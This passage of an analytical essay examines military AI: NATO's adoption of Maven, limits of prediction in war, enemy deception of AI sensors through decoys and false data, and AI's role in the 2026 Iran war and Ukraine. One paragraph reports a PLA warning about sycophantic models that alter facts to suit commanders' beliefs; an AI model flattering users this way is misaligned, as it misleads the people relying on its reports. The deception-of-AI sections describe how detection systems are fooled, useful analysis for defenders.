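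### NATO adopts Maven

NATO has moved quickly with Maven despite its lack of authority. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement by the alliance's communications agency, NCIA, reports that NATO took six months to go from a requirement to a purchase, finalised on 25 March 2025. NATO did not run a competition, according to Janes, and nine member countries were already using the software. NATO's version reached what the alliance calls full operational capability on 22 June 2026, about 21 months after work on the requirement began.

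That milestone covers the alliance's own command structure, which is much smaller than its members' armed forces combined. SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters, reports in *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* that further introduction at subordinate headquarters is still to come. Having Maven at a NATO headquarters in Belgium does not by itself give a Finnish rocket battery access to Dutch images.

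The system does address one of the release problems. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, the officer in charge of the system's AI says that when a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", staff can attach that restriction to the image itself. The software then keeps the image out of the targeting tools. A country may be more willing to share an image if software enforces its conditions than if an officer has to remember them.

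Staff from all 32 NATO members took part in a 2026 exercise that used Maven, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *Exercise STEADFAST DETERRENCE 2026 Concludes*. The figures NATO officials cite are mostly counts, such as more than 10,000 users, over 50 applications and 15 connected systems. These are evidence that staffs have the software, but weak evidence that the alliance fights better with it. A better measure would be the time between one country's sensor finding a target and another country's weapon receiving the order. After two headquarters had installed the system, a vice admiral quoted by Janes said they were "at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

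American forces in Europe use their own version of Maven, which runs on computers in Ohio and stores its data in Pennsylvania, so a request from Stuttgart crosses the Atlantic and back. Major General John Phillips, who runs communications for the US command there, called this unacceptable in AFCEA's *Finland Reaches Milestone With NATO*. The extra distance adds only a fraction of a second, but staff in Germany could lose the tool if an enemy cut the transatlantic links.

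### When an ally stops sharing

On 5 March 2025, the CIA director confirmed that the United States had paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Presidents Trump and Zelensky had argued in front of reporters at the White House the week before. The United States also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US government buys. It resumed sharing on 11 March, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire.

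The pause was too short to show clearly how much it hurt Ukrainian forces, but it showed that a working link between two countries can stop within days for reasons unrelated to technology. NATO completed its purchase of Maven two weeks after the pause ended, so the episode did not deter the alliance from buying American software.

A second case came in October 2026, when Ukraine reported that someone had restricted its use of Starshield, the military version of Starlink, so that terminals stopped working on fast-moving vehicles and aircraft. Gray's *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (2026) reports that this hampered Ukraine's interceptor drones. Fox and Lion's *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (2026) reports that Kyiv blamed Washington, Elon Musk said the US military decides the limits, and Trump said he was not responsible.

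A Palantir executive then assured Europeans that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's Maven. NATO officials also say that the alliance owns the data, keeps it on its own servers and controls software updates. If so, a sudden shutdown is unlikely, but NATO would be left with an ageing system if Palantir stopped supplying new versions. If Washington withheld intelligence, as it did from Ukraine, Maven would keep running but would have less to show its users.

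### Release software, allied data and dependence

Automating release decisions could remove much of the paperwork. The American version of Maven includes Machine-Assisted Disclosure, which CSIS describes as a portal that tracks requests, helps staff search release policies with a language model and automatically sends approved material to partner networks. If a headquarters wanted to release 1,000 detections a day and an officer needed five minutes for each, the reviews would take about 83 hours of work. If software could safely handle 95% of them, the remaining 50 would take about four hours.

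The tool would need careful testing, because nobody can take a secret back once an ally has seen it. It would also depend on the original labels, so if officers mark everything NOFORN, the software will only withhold it faster. A better model could suggest less restrictive labels, but someone with the authority to share the data would still have to accept them.

Sharing with allies is worth the trouble because they have things the United States lacks. Finland has a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia, and Ukraine has battlefield footage and experience in making huge numbers of cheap drones. European companies are also building tools for Maven. NATO's innovation programme received 425 applications for one round and chose 10 prototypes, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*.

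The United States can also use its own sensors and weapons, so poor sharing need not slow an American strike, but it does mean that allied forces contribute less. Lin-Greenberg notes that during NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, many members had few guided weapons and little training with them, so a small number of allies carried out most of the campaign. AI could similarly divide members that have it from those that don't.

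Giving everyone the same American platform would narrow that gap and replace many separate connections between national systems. It would also make them all dependent on one supplier and one government, which several European governments want to avoid. The Dutch parliament has called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and France and Germany have reportedly opted out of Maven. France tested its own system, Arcadia, at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026 (Euronews, 2026). Palantir's chief executive has called Europe's turn away from American technology reckless (Oren, 2026, *Palantir’s clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*). He has an obvious commercial interest, but some European officials also admit that Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale and operational experience (The Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir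 as militaries seek US alternatives*).

Dependence on American AI models would be easier to reduce than dependence on the platform that connects the data, because staff build their applications and daily work around the platform. According to Rozouvan's *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, NATO's Maven can already run models from the French company Mistral as well as from Meta. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and it could keep Maven during that time.

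Common data standards would make it easier to change platforms. NATO's Maven follows the alliance's standards for labelling data, so Arcadia could in principle read the same labels and respect the same restrictions. France could then leave Maven and still share data with its allies. NATO could test this in an exercise by sending a day's data from Maven to Arcadia and timing how long a French staff needs before it can plan a strike using a Dutch image.

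## Friction, enemy deception and the limits of prediction

Even if an ally sends a staff a perfect image of a radar truck, the enemy may move the truck before it can be hit, or it may be an inflatable decoy. Some sceptics think such difficulties are inherent in war and would limit even a military that had solved all its problems with data, money, testing and training. Many of them start from the work of Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought Napoleon and whose book *On War* was published in 1832, the year after he died.

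### Friction and the opposing will

Clausewitz, in *On War*, uses the word friction for the accidents, errors, fear, fatigue and uncertainty that separate real war from war on paper. He compares it to the troubles of a traveller who expects an easy end to the day's journey but finds no fresh horses at the next station, then meets hills, bad roads and darkness, and is glad to reach even a miserable room. An army is made up of individuals, and even the least important of them can delay it. Rain can make a battalion's three-hour march take eight hours, and fog can keep a report from reaching the general.

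An enemy who reacts makes war harder to predict. Clausewitz compares war to a match between two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other. He thought these reactions work against any regular plan, and that commanders have to act on unclear information. But he thought some parts of war were easier to predict than others, and he expected theory to work better for tactics than for strategy because physical things matter more in tactics. Goldfarb and Lindsay reached much the same conclusion about AI.

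The historian Alan Beyerchen restated this in modern mathematical terms in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War* (1992). In a linear system, effects are proportional to causes, and an analyst can solve the parts separately and add up the answers. Neither is true of war. A beaten army, for example, abandons weapons and loses men to desertion, which lowers morale and leads to more desertion. Beyerchen emphasizes Clausewitz's comparison of his theory to an object suspended between three magnets. A pendulum released over three equal magnets obeys Newton's laws, but it swings in a pattern nobody can repeat, because nobody can release it from exactly the same place twice.

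Beyerchen's essay interprets a book and does not measure how unpredictable any war was. The weather is the standard example of a system in which small causes can have large effects, yet tomorrow's forecast is still useful. It therefore makes more sense to ask which things in war a more capable AI could predict, and how far ahead. The answer depends on whether the uncertainty comes from missing facts, from small causes with large effects, or from an enemy who changes behaviour because someone is predicting it.

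### Missing facts

More intelligence helps most when the fact being sought exists and has left some trace. AI can search more images than any staff, combine weak clues and suggest where to send the next drone. King (2023), in *AI At War*, thinks this will be AI's main military use and calls it a new way of seeing "the other side of the hill". He still expects fog and friction to persist, partly because a tiny change in surroundings, he argued, makes a learning system useless. General models have since weakened that argument.

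Much ordinary bad luck is predictable in bulk. If each of 1,000 lorries has a 2% chance of breaking down today, independently of the others, a planner can expect about 20 breakdowns and will usually see between 11 and 29. The planner needs enough spares but doesn't need to know which lorries will fail. A hard frost that stops hundreds of engines at once would break the assumption of independence.

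Processing cannot extract information that the data does not contain, a rule known in information theory as the data processing inequality. If a photograph of a closed shed would look the same whether the shed held a missile launcher or a tractor, no software can tell from that photograph which is inside. A better model may incorporate the fact that this enemy tends to hide launchers in sheds, but that is additional information, and so is a heat reading from another sensor. Some facts also do not exist yet. For example, no one can discover an enemy general's decision about where to attack before the general has made it.

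### How far ahead a forecast can reach

Small causes with large effects put a different sort of limit on forecasting, which has a simple formula. Suppose a forecast starts with an error *e*₀ that grows exponentially at rate *r*, and becomes useless once the error reaches a tolerable maximum *E*. The time until then, the forecast horizon, is

$$T = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{E}{e_0}\right)$$

Suppose a staff wants to predict an enemy column's position to within 10 kilometres. It knows the column's present position to within 100 metres, which is 1% of the tolerable error. If errors double every six hours, *r* is about 0.116 per hour and the horizon is about 40 hours.

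| Error in the starting position | Share of tolerable error | Forecast horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 1% | About 40 hours |
| 10 metres | 0.1% | About 60 hours |
| 1 metre | 0.01% | About 80 hours |
| 1 centimetre | 0.0001% | About 120 hours |

Making the data a hundred times better extends the forecast by 40 hours, and the next hundredfold improvement adds only another 40. Slowing the growth of errors can achieve as much as improving the data. If errors doubled every 12 hours instead of every six, the original 100-metre measurement would be good for 80 hours. A commander can sometimes slow the growth of errors for friendly forces by choosing a simpler plan with more slack, so that one late unit does not delay all the others.

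The six-hour doubling time is invented, and different things in the same war would have different doubling times. A division's fuel use next week is probably easier to forecast than which of its companies will break this afternoon. The formula also assumes that the forecaster has the right model of how events unfold. If today's forecasts fail mainly because people misunderstand the enemy, a superhuman planner could gain much more than the table suggests, at least until it understood the enemy well enough that starting errors limited its forecasts.

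### Chaos in simple combat models

In *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991) of RAND, an American research organisation, found this kind of instability in a simulated battle with very few rules. Each side called for reinforcements according to the state of the fighting, and making one side stronger sometimes gave it a worse result. They linked these reversals to mathematical chaos and showed that larger, more complex models can have the same problem.

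A hypothetical example shows how extra strength can hurt. A force loses 50 soldiers an hour, calls for 300 reserves when it is down to 800, and receives them four hours later. If it starts with 1,000 soldiers, it calls for reserves at hour four, receives them at hour eight, and has 850 soldiers at hour nine. If it starts with 1,100, it doesn't call until hour six, so at hour nine it has only 650 soldiers and the reserves are still an hour away. An enemy attack at hour nine could therefore defeat the force that started with more soldiers.

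Many people use combat models to compare two weapons or plans, though few expect them to predict the exact course of a battle. *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models* (1997), a journal version of the study, points out that even this comparison is reliable only if adding strength never makes the outcome worse. The same condition would apply to an AI planner that tests plans in a simulator. Otherwise, it might recommend 1,000 troops over 1,100 because of a quirk in the simulator's rule for calling reserves.

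In *Reducing Non-Monotonicities in Combat Models*, Vinyard (2001) explored the RAND model's 18 parameters, including the size of each side and the delay before reinforcements arrive. He found reversals across broad regions of the parameter space. In one test, rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic were enough to change the outcome after 3,278 steps. *Dynamical instability in combat models* also attributes some of the instability to computer arithmetic, and some to timing problems when a battle crosses a threshold.

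These results are better evidence about models than about battles. A real commander with 1,100 soldiers who saw an attack coming would call for reserves early, whatever the rule, and so would a capable AI. Vinyard also found that adding random variation to the model could either smooth out the reversals or make them worse. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, likewise found that the placement and amount of randomness matter a great deal. Used carefully, many varied runs can show which plan usually does better even when no single run is reliable.

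### An enemy who avoids being predictable

Better data and better models help less when the enemy has a reason to be unpredictable. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, the political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025) considers a military with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. He argues that opponents in war learn to vary their choices unpredictably, so even a perfect intelligence would often lose.

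Game theory makes the point exact. Suppose a convoy can take a northern or a southern road, and its enemy can ambush only one. An ambush in the north destroys 80% of the convoy and one in the south destroys 40%. If the convoy picks its road at random, going north one time in three, it loses 26.7% on average whichever road the enemy chooses:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times 80\% = \tfrac{2}{3}\times 40\% \approx 26.7\%$$

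An ambusher with superhuman intelligence who knew these odds could do no better than one who tossed a coin. But this holds only if the convoy chooses at random, and people are bad at that. A clever enemy might notice, for example, that drivers avoid a road for a few days after an ambush. Random choice also protects only against prediction, so it would not help if the enemy saw the convoy leave or had enough drones to cover both roads.

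Weisiger uses the example of Germany's 1940 invasion of France, which relied on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. Had the Allies recognised the plan sooner and moved forces back towards the Ardennes, they could have cut the attackers off. He thinks an AGI might have identified this plan as the best available gamble, but it would still have been a gamble. This seems right for a single campaign between equals, but over hundreds of smaller engagements, a side that consistently chose slightly better gambles could build up a large advantage.

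### Deceiving the machine

An enemy can also try to deceive an AI system about what is in front of it. The Marines mentioned earlier, who fooled a camera, did so in an experiment by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Business Insider's account of Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system with a team of Marines. The Marines then devised a game to test it. Eight of them put the robot in the middle of a roundabout and tried to get close enough to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two giggled as they approached under a cardboard box, and one walked up holding branches from a fir tree.

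The story is good evidence that a system trained on a narrow set of examples can miss things a person would find absurd. It is weaker evidence about current general models, which can recognize a cardboard box and might well flag a moving one as suspicious. Engineers could also add somersaulting Marines to the training data fairly quickly, but a deception usually has to work only once, and the enemy chooses when to try it.

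Decoys are a more lasting problem. Suppose an enemy hides 100 missile launchers among 400 decoys, and the attacker fires one missile at everything its software marks as a launcher.

| What the software marks | Launchers hit | Decoys hit | Share of missiles that hit launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of launchers, 20% of decoys | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| 95% of launchers, 5% of decoys | 95 | 20 | 83% |
| 95% of both, because they look identical | 95 | 380 | 20% |

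Better software makes it much easier to tell decoys from real launchers while the decoys are imperfect. Once the two look identical to the available sensors, the attacker needs another kind of sensor, or has to watch long enough to see which launchers have crews and fuel lorries. The defender then has to fake those too, which costs more.

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), train for this contest. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Defense One), report that troops learn to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data to an opponent's systems and to swamp its battlefield computers with noise. They add that the PLA's newspaper divided the targets into data, algorithms and computing power, and recommended attacking all three at once. In January 2026, *People's Daily* described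 AI-generated decoys, which Chinascope's summary says are meant to make opponents waste their fire while the real forces slip through the gaps. The training and newspaper articles show what the PLA intends to do, but not that it can deceive the best American systems. Putting false data into an opponent's secret training set is much harder than disguising a vehicle.

AI can also mislead its own side without enemy deception. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports a PLA warning about models that alter facts to suit their users' existing beliefs. If a commander is convinced that the enemy will attack in the north, such a model might leave out activity in the south, which that commander most needs to hear about.

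### RAND's four competitions

In January 2026 RAND published *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a broader attempt to work out whom AI would favour. Burdette and colleagues (2026) examine quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the US military to use AI in ways that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how.

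Their advice on mission command bears most directly on prediction. AI can read every report that reaches headquarters at once, but some reports never arrive. This makes it harder for one headquarters to run a whole war, which many people expect AI to make possible. If a bridge falls and jamming blocks the report, the platoon at the river knows but headquarters does not, however good its AI is. A less capable model with the platoon may then make a better decision than a more capable one far away.

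The case for local command is most convincing against an enemy who can hide, jam signals and attack networks. When communications work, processing data can be a tighter limit than collecting it. Maven's daily targets reportedly rose fivefold after it gained a language model, presumably not because it had five times as many sensors. A headquarters could therefore get used to central control against a weaker opponent and find that it fails against a stronger one.

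The advice to invest in deception fits what others expect. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre thinks AI will make it harder for forces to hide and so make camouflage and decoys more valuable. A 2021 paper for the Australian Department of Defence summed up AI's near-term usefulness as "find and fool", because learning systems are very good at spotting hidden objects but also easy to trick. The balance between hiding and finding will probably differ by place, since a ship on the open sea can be disguised as fewer things than a lorry in a city.

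The case for quantity rests partly on a formula from the First World War. Under the engineer Frederick Lanchester's square law, a force's fighting strength is the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units:

$$\text{strength} = \text{quality} \times \text{number}^2$$

Under Lanchester's square law, a side with half as many drones as its enemy wins only if each of its drones is more than four times as effective. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable* describes an example in which 950 cheap drones beat a smaller number of better ones. The law assumes that every drone can attack any enemy drone. If the drones must fight one at a time through a narrow gap, twice the numbers offsets only twice the quality. Drones that lack the range to reach the fight add nothing. Even so, a country with much better AI in each drone could lose to one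 that builds many more drones.

Superior intelligence seems most likely to give an advantage in cyberattack, and Weisiger agrees that this is the most plausible case. A software flaw is an unknown fact that stays in place until someone finds it. The defender's AI can look for the same flaw and fix it first, which is one reason to value resilience, the ability to keep working after a break-in. Weisiger adds that an AGI would have no reliable way into computers that aren't connected to other networks. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, got into such a system, apparently on a USB drive, so isolation makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

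### Reacting instead of predicting

People who expect more from AI can accept most of this and reply that a fast enough military does not need long forecasts. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* describes AI shortening military decisions from days to minutes. In the example of the column, a staff that takes three days to turn observations into orders is planning well beyond the 40-hour horizon. If it gets a new position accurate to 100 metres every 12 hours, the error doubles only twice between updates and never exceeds 400 metres. Speed can therefore help more than a large improvement in data.

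The reply works best for quick actions, such as steering an interceptor or switching radio frequencies. It works less well for moving a brigade, which can take a day or more, and hardly at all for ammunition that factories must start making months before use. Weisiger makes the related point that any system that gives one side a big advantage becomes the other side's main target, so even an army with AGI would depend on how quickly it could replace its losses.

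An enemy can also exploit fast reactions. If a system sends drones to meet every apparent attack within minutes, cheap feints can exhaust it or draw it out of position. Waiting for a second source to confirm an attack reduces this danger but gives up some speed. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) also raises the question of how people would keep control of a war fought at machine speed.

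### Plans that survive a wrong forecast

A planner can also prepare for many possible futures instead of only the most likely one. The table gives hypothetical chances of holding a front under two plans.

| Where the enemy attacks | Most forces in the north | Large central reserve |
|---|---|---|
| North | 95% | 75% |
| Centre | 30% | 70% |
| South | 20% | 65% |

If the staff thinks there is a 60% chance of an attack in the north and a 20% chance of each of the other two, the northern plan holds 67% of the time and the central reserve 72%. The northern plan becomes the better choice only if the staff is more than 68% sure that the attack will come in the north. The reserve also limits the damage if the enemy discovers the plan. An enemy who knew about the northern plan would attack in the south, where it holds only 20% of the time. The reserve holds at least 65% of the time wherever the enemy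 attacks.

A human staff might examine three possible attacks, but an AI could examine thousands and look for a plan that does acceptably well in nearly all of them. This approach answers more of Clausewitz's objection than speed does, because it works even for slow decisions and against an enemy who adapts. But in the most likely case, the attack in the north, the reserve does 20 percentage points worse than the specialised plan. The approach also depends on the planner having imagined roughly the right kinds of attack.

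### Making the enemy's friction worse

A military can win without removing friction if its enemy suffers more of it. John Boyd, an American fighter pilot turned strategist, complained that Clausewitz paid too much attention to reducing one's own friction and too little to increasing the enemy's. An article in War on the Rocks argues that this misreads Clausewitz, because friction is a condition of fighting, not something one side can transfer to the other. That may be right about Clausewitz, but jamming, decoys and false orders do make an enemy's job harder. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019) suggested that deception might even be AI's "killer app".

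AI could also reduce some of the causes of friction. Clausewitz thought that danger and physical exertion might be the greatest of these, and machines feel neither fear nor fatigue. A force that replaced many of its frontline soldiers with drones would suffer less from both, though batteries would still fail in the cold and the people who repair the drones would still get tired and come under fire.

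Watts's *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that technology had not eliminated friction. But the American-led coalition defeated Iraq in about six weeks despite plenty of friction, which shows how little it can matter to the result. Friction is therefore a good reason to doubt that AI will make war predictable or cheap, but a poor reason to think AI cannot give one side a large advantage. That advantage depends more on whether the other side also has good AI, or at least good decoys.

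Clausewitz recognised only experience of war as a remedy for friction. He considered peacetime exercises a weak substitute, but he thought they still helped, because a soldier who had met a difficulty even once was already half acquainted with it. The equivalent for AI would be exercises in which a separate team plants decoys, cuts the links and feeds the system false reports. Singer and Graham write that the PLA already drills its people to notice when their machines are wrong.

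## What AI has delivered in recent wars

The wars in Iran and Ukraine test military AI better than any exercise because they are fought against a real enemy. AI can be useful in war in four ways, which people often confuse: saving staff time, raising the tempo of operations, doing more damage to the enemy's ability to fight, and helping to achieve the war's political aim. In Iran, the American gains in staff time and tempo were large. Gains in damage to Iran's ability to fight were disputed, and gains toward the political aim were hard to find.

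### How Maven turns data into a strike

The Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports on one map. Computer vision draws a yellow box around anything in live video that looks like a target, and an analyst checks the label. The software then ranks the available aircraft and weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel needed. An officer chooses from the list, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Staff used to move each detection by hand between eight or nine systems, according to Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. CSIS based much of its description of Maven on Palantir's documents and Pentagon demonstrations, so it describes how the system is meant to work.

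Language models let analysts query and combine what computer vision detects. An analyst can ask about the battlefield in ordinary English, and the model can look for patterns across thousands of detections collected over several weeks. It can also suggest courses of action, or rank every radar station and missile battery by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that after an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

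The reported figure of 5,000 targets a day measures how many targets staff can process with these tools, not how many they get right. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. At 60% accuracy, analysts would have to catch about 400 mistakes in every 1,000 labels, though newer models have probably improved on this.

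### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence on staff time comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history.

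The comparison covers the number of people in the cell and the pace of their work, but leaves out the analysts elsewhere who supplied intelligence and the engineers who kept the software running. It also can't separate the effect of AI from that of twenty years of better networks and ordinary software, and the 2003 cell was working against a real Iraqi enemy trying to survive. Still, even if the true number were 200 people instead of 20, that would be a tenfold reduction in staff, and a small headquarters is much easier to hide.

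The corps' eventual goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. At that rate, 20 people could give each decision an average of 72 seconds of one person's time.

### From 5,000 targets a day to 342

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, put the total at 5,500 on 11 March, the twelfth day, so the pace averaged roughly 460 targets a day up to then and 290 a day afterwards.

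| Period | American targets struck per day | Share of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | More than 1,000 | 20% |
| Days 2 to 12 | About 410 | 8% |
| Days 13 to 38 | About 290 | 6% |
| Whole campaign | About 342 | 7% |

The 7% doesn't measure efficiency, because nobody intended to strike everything Maven could process. A staff needs many more candidate targets than it will strike, because some turn out to be duplicates, empty buildings or sites too close to civilians, and others aren't worth a missile. Spare capacity also lets a commander choose better targets and recheck those that move.

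But the figures make it unlikely that target processing limited the pace of strikes on an average day. Staff could reportedly process 1,000 targets a day before Maven had a language model, almost three times the average number of daily strikes. The language model may have saved work or improved the choice of targets, but it probably did not add many strikes. Computer vision is more likely to have done so. At the old rate of fewer than 100 targets a day, a headquarters would have processed fewer than 3,800 in 38 days, unless it had added staff or prepared its list beforehand.

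The first day's targets had to some extent been prepared in advance. Some reports credit Claude with suggesting them, but CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that American forces were working from a list that Central Command had long kept. Claude may have helped to rank those targets and match them with weapons. The first day is therefore better evidence that AI can help a staff carry out a large plan quickly than that it can find 1,000 new targets overnight.

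### What set the lower rate

In the first week the tightest limit was probably the supply of long-range missiles. The pace eased after the first day, and CSIS thinks Central Command was saving its Tomahawks and similar missiles, which cost about $3.5 million each. FPRI's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* estimates that the coalition used 375 Tomahawks in four days. At the current production rate of 85 a year, replacing them would take 53 months. Navy Times' *Is the US running out of Tomahawk missiles?* (2026) reports that the United States had fired at least 850 by the end of March. At the same rate, 850 missiles would take ten years to produce.

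The strikes picked up again between days 7 and 10. By then the coalition had weakened Iran's air defences enough for aircraft to fly over much of the country and drop cheaper, plentiful bombs. FPRI judged that 21 of the 35 types of munition it tracked were still in good supply. Its total of 5,197 munitions includes Israeli weapons and interceptors fired by Gulf states, so dividing it by the number of American targets would not show how many munitions the US used per target.

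A later CSIS analysis, reported in Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*, found that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war but would need at least three years to rebuild several important stocks. Munitions supplies therefore seem to have limited how American forces attacked more than the total number of targets they could attack. The worst shortage was of defensive interceptors. The United States used at least half of its THAAD interceptors and almost half of its Patriots, according to CSIS figures in The Jerusalem Post. After fighting resumed in July, it had fewer than 1,000 Patriots left, according to CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*.

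CSET also describes a decades-old 72-hour cycle for planning each day's air missions. Unless a commander keeps some aircraft free for urgent targets, a target that Maven finds in a minute may not be assigned a plane for three days. CSET thinks AI could shorten this cycle too, but individual units keep much of the necessary data in PowerPoint slides and their own spreadsheets.

Later in the war, worthwhile targets ran short. Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026) reports that American forces never struck 20% of the targets they had designated for the 38-day campaign. If the 13,000 they struck were the other 80%, the list had about 16,250 targets, and a staff that could process 5,000 a day would finish it in just over three days. Many of the remaining targets were underground, dispersed or mobile, according to EurAsian Times' *U.S. Draws Up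 New Iran “Hit List”* (2026).

In July the United States bombed the area around the Strait of Hormuz for thirteen nights. Cooper then advised stopping because his forces had hit most of the designated targets there, and President Trump paused the strikes on 24 July. JINSA's *Iran War Update 7.27.26* (2026) adds that press reports gave dwindling munitions as another reason, while Trump said mediators had asked for another chance to negotiate. No one has published an estimate of how much each reason mattered, but faster software would not have removed any of them.

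### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, 123 of them children. KEYT, an American television station, reported that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not released them by late November. Most of what is known comes from unnamed officials.

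The school building was once part of a military base. By 2016 a fence separated the two, and The New York Times (2026) found satellite images showing a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target in the data it passed to Central Command. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went into a system that was not connected to the main one, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

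Accounts of AI's role in the strike on an Iranian school have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. By September, officials involved in the Pentagon's review had told Bloomberg that staff had relied too much on AI. They also blamed old intelligence and deep cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian deaths. Central Command's team for preventing such deaths had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site. Erfan (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report under the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, which goes further than the officials did.

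The officials said that staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

The two accounts are compatible. The mistake was in the database long before the war, so AI did not create it, and a slow review of the same file might have missed it too. But an analyst with an hour could have looked at a recent photograph, which would probably have been impossible in a minute. AI could also do this check if someone asked for it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that militaries rarely ask for such features.

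One disaster isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and the Pentagon has not published one for the other targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American use of the software in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm.

### What the strikes achieved

Iran's daily missile attacks fell by 90% after the fifth day and its drone attacks by about 83%, according to FPRI. The bombing surely caused some of this decline, though Iran may also have been saving its weapons. In May, Cooper told senators that the campaign had cut Iran's defence industry by 90% and badly damaged its missile, drone and naval forces.

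The Washington Post had just reported a confidential CIA estimate that Iran still had more than three-quarters of its mobile launchers and missiles. Cooper said the published numbers were wrong, according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school. Cooper's claim about industry and the CIA's estimate of launchers could both be right, because launchers can be moved and factories can't. If so, the campaign did the least damage to the weapons that were hardest to find, and those are the weapons better AI should help most in finding.

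The evidence that AI protected American aircrews is clearer. The general in charge of Air Force special operations credited it with cutting the time it took to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 260 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a warning delayed that long could easily arrive after the danger had passed or the missile had hit.

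The political results were much poorer. Cooper said American forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days, but he defined those objectives as damage to Iran's forces. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son succeeded him. In late November, nearly nine months after the war began, O'Connor reported that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

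### AI-guided drones in Ukraine

In Ukraine, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to a March 2025 CSIS report cited by Steckler.

Suppose a drone costs $500, plus $300 for a guidance module.

| | Without AI guidance | With AI guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drones that reach the target | 15% | 75% |
| Flights for each arrival | 6.7 | 1.3 |
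| Cost of drones for each arrival | About $3,300 | About $1,070 |

The module raises the price of each drone by 60% but cuts the cost of reaching a target by about two-thirds. It lets each pilot reach five times as many targets in the same time, which may matter more than the saving to an army that needs three months to train a pilot. A drone that reaches its target does not always destroy it, though, and Steckler notes that the strikes are still not very precise. The percentages are also more than a year and a half old, and both jammers and drones have changed since.

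In August 2026, every drone still needed a pilot and many needed a whole crew, partly because of camouflage. A Ukrainian drone maker told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the rest are hidden. It is much easier for software to follow a tank that a person has pointed out than to find one under a net.

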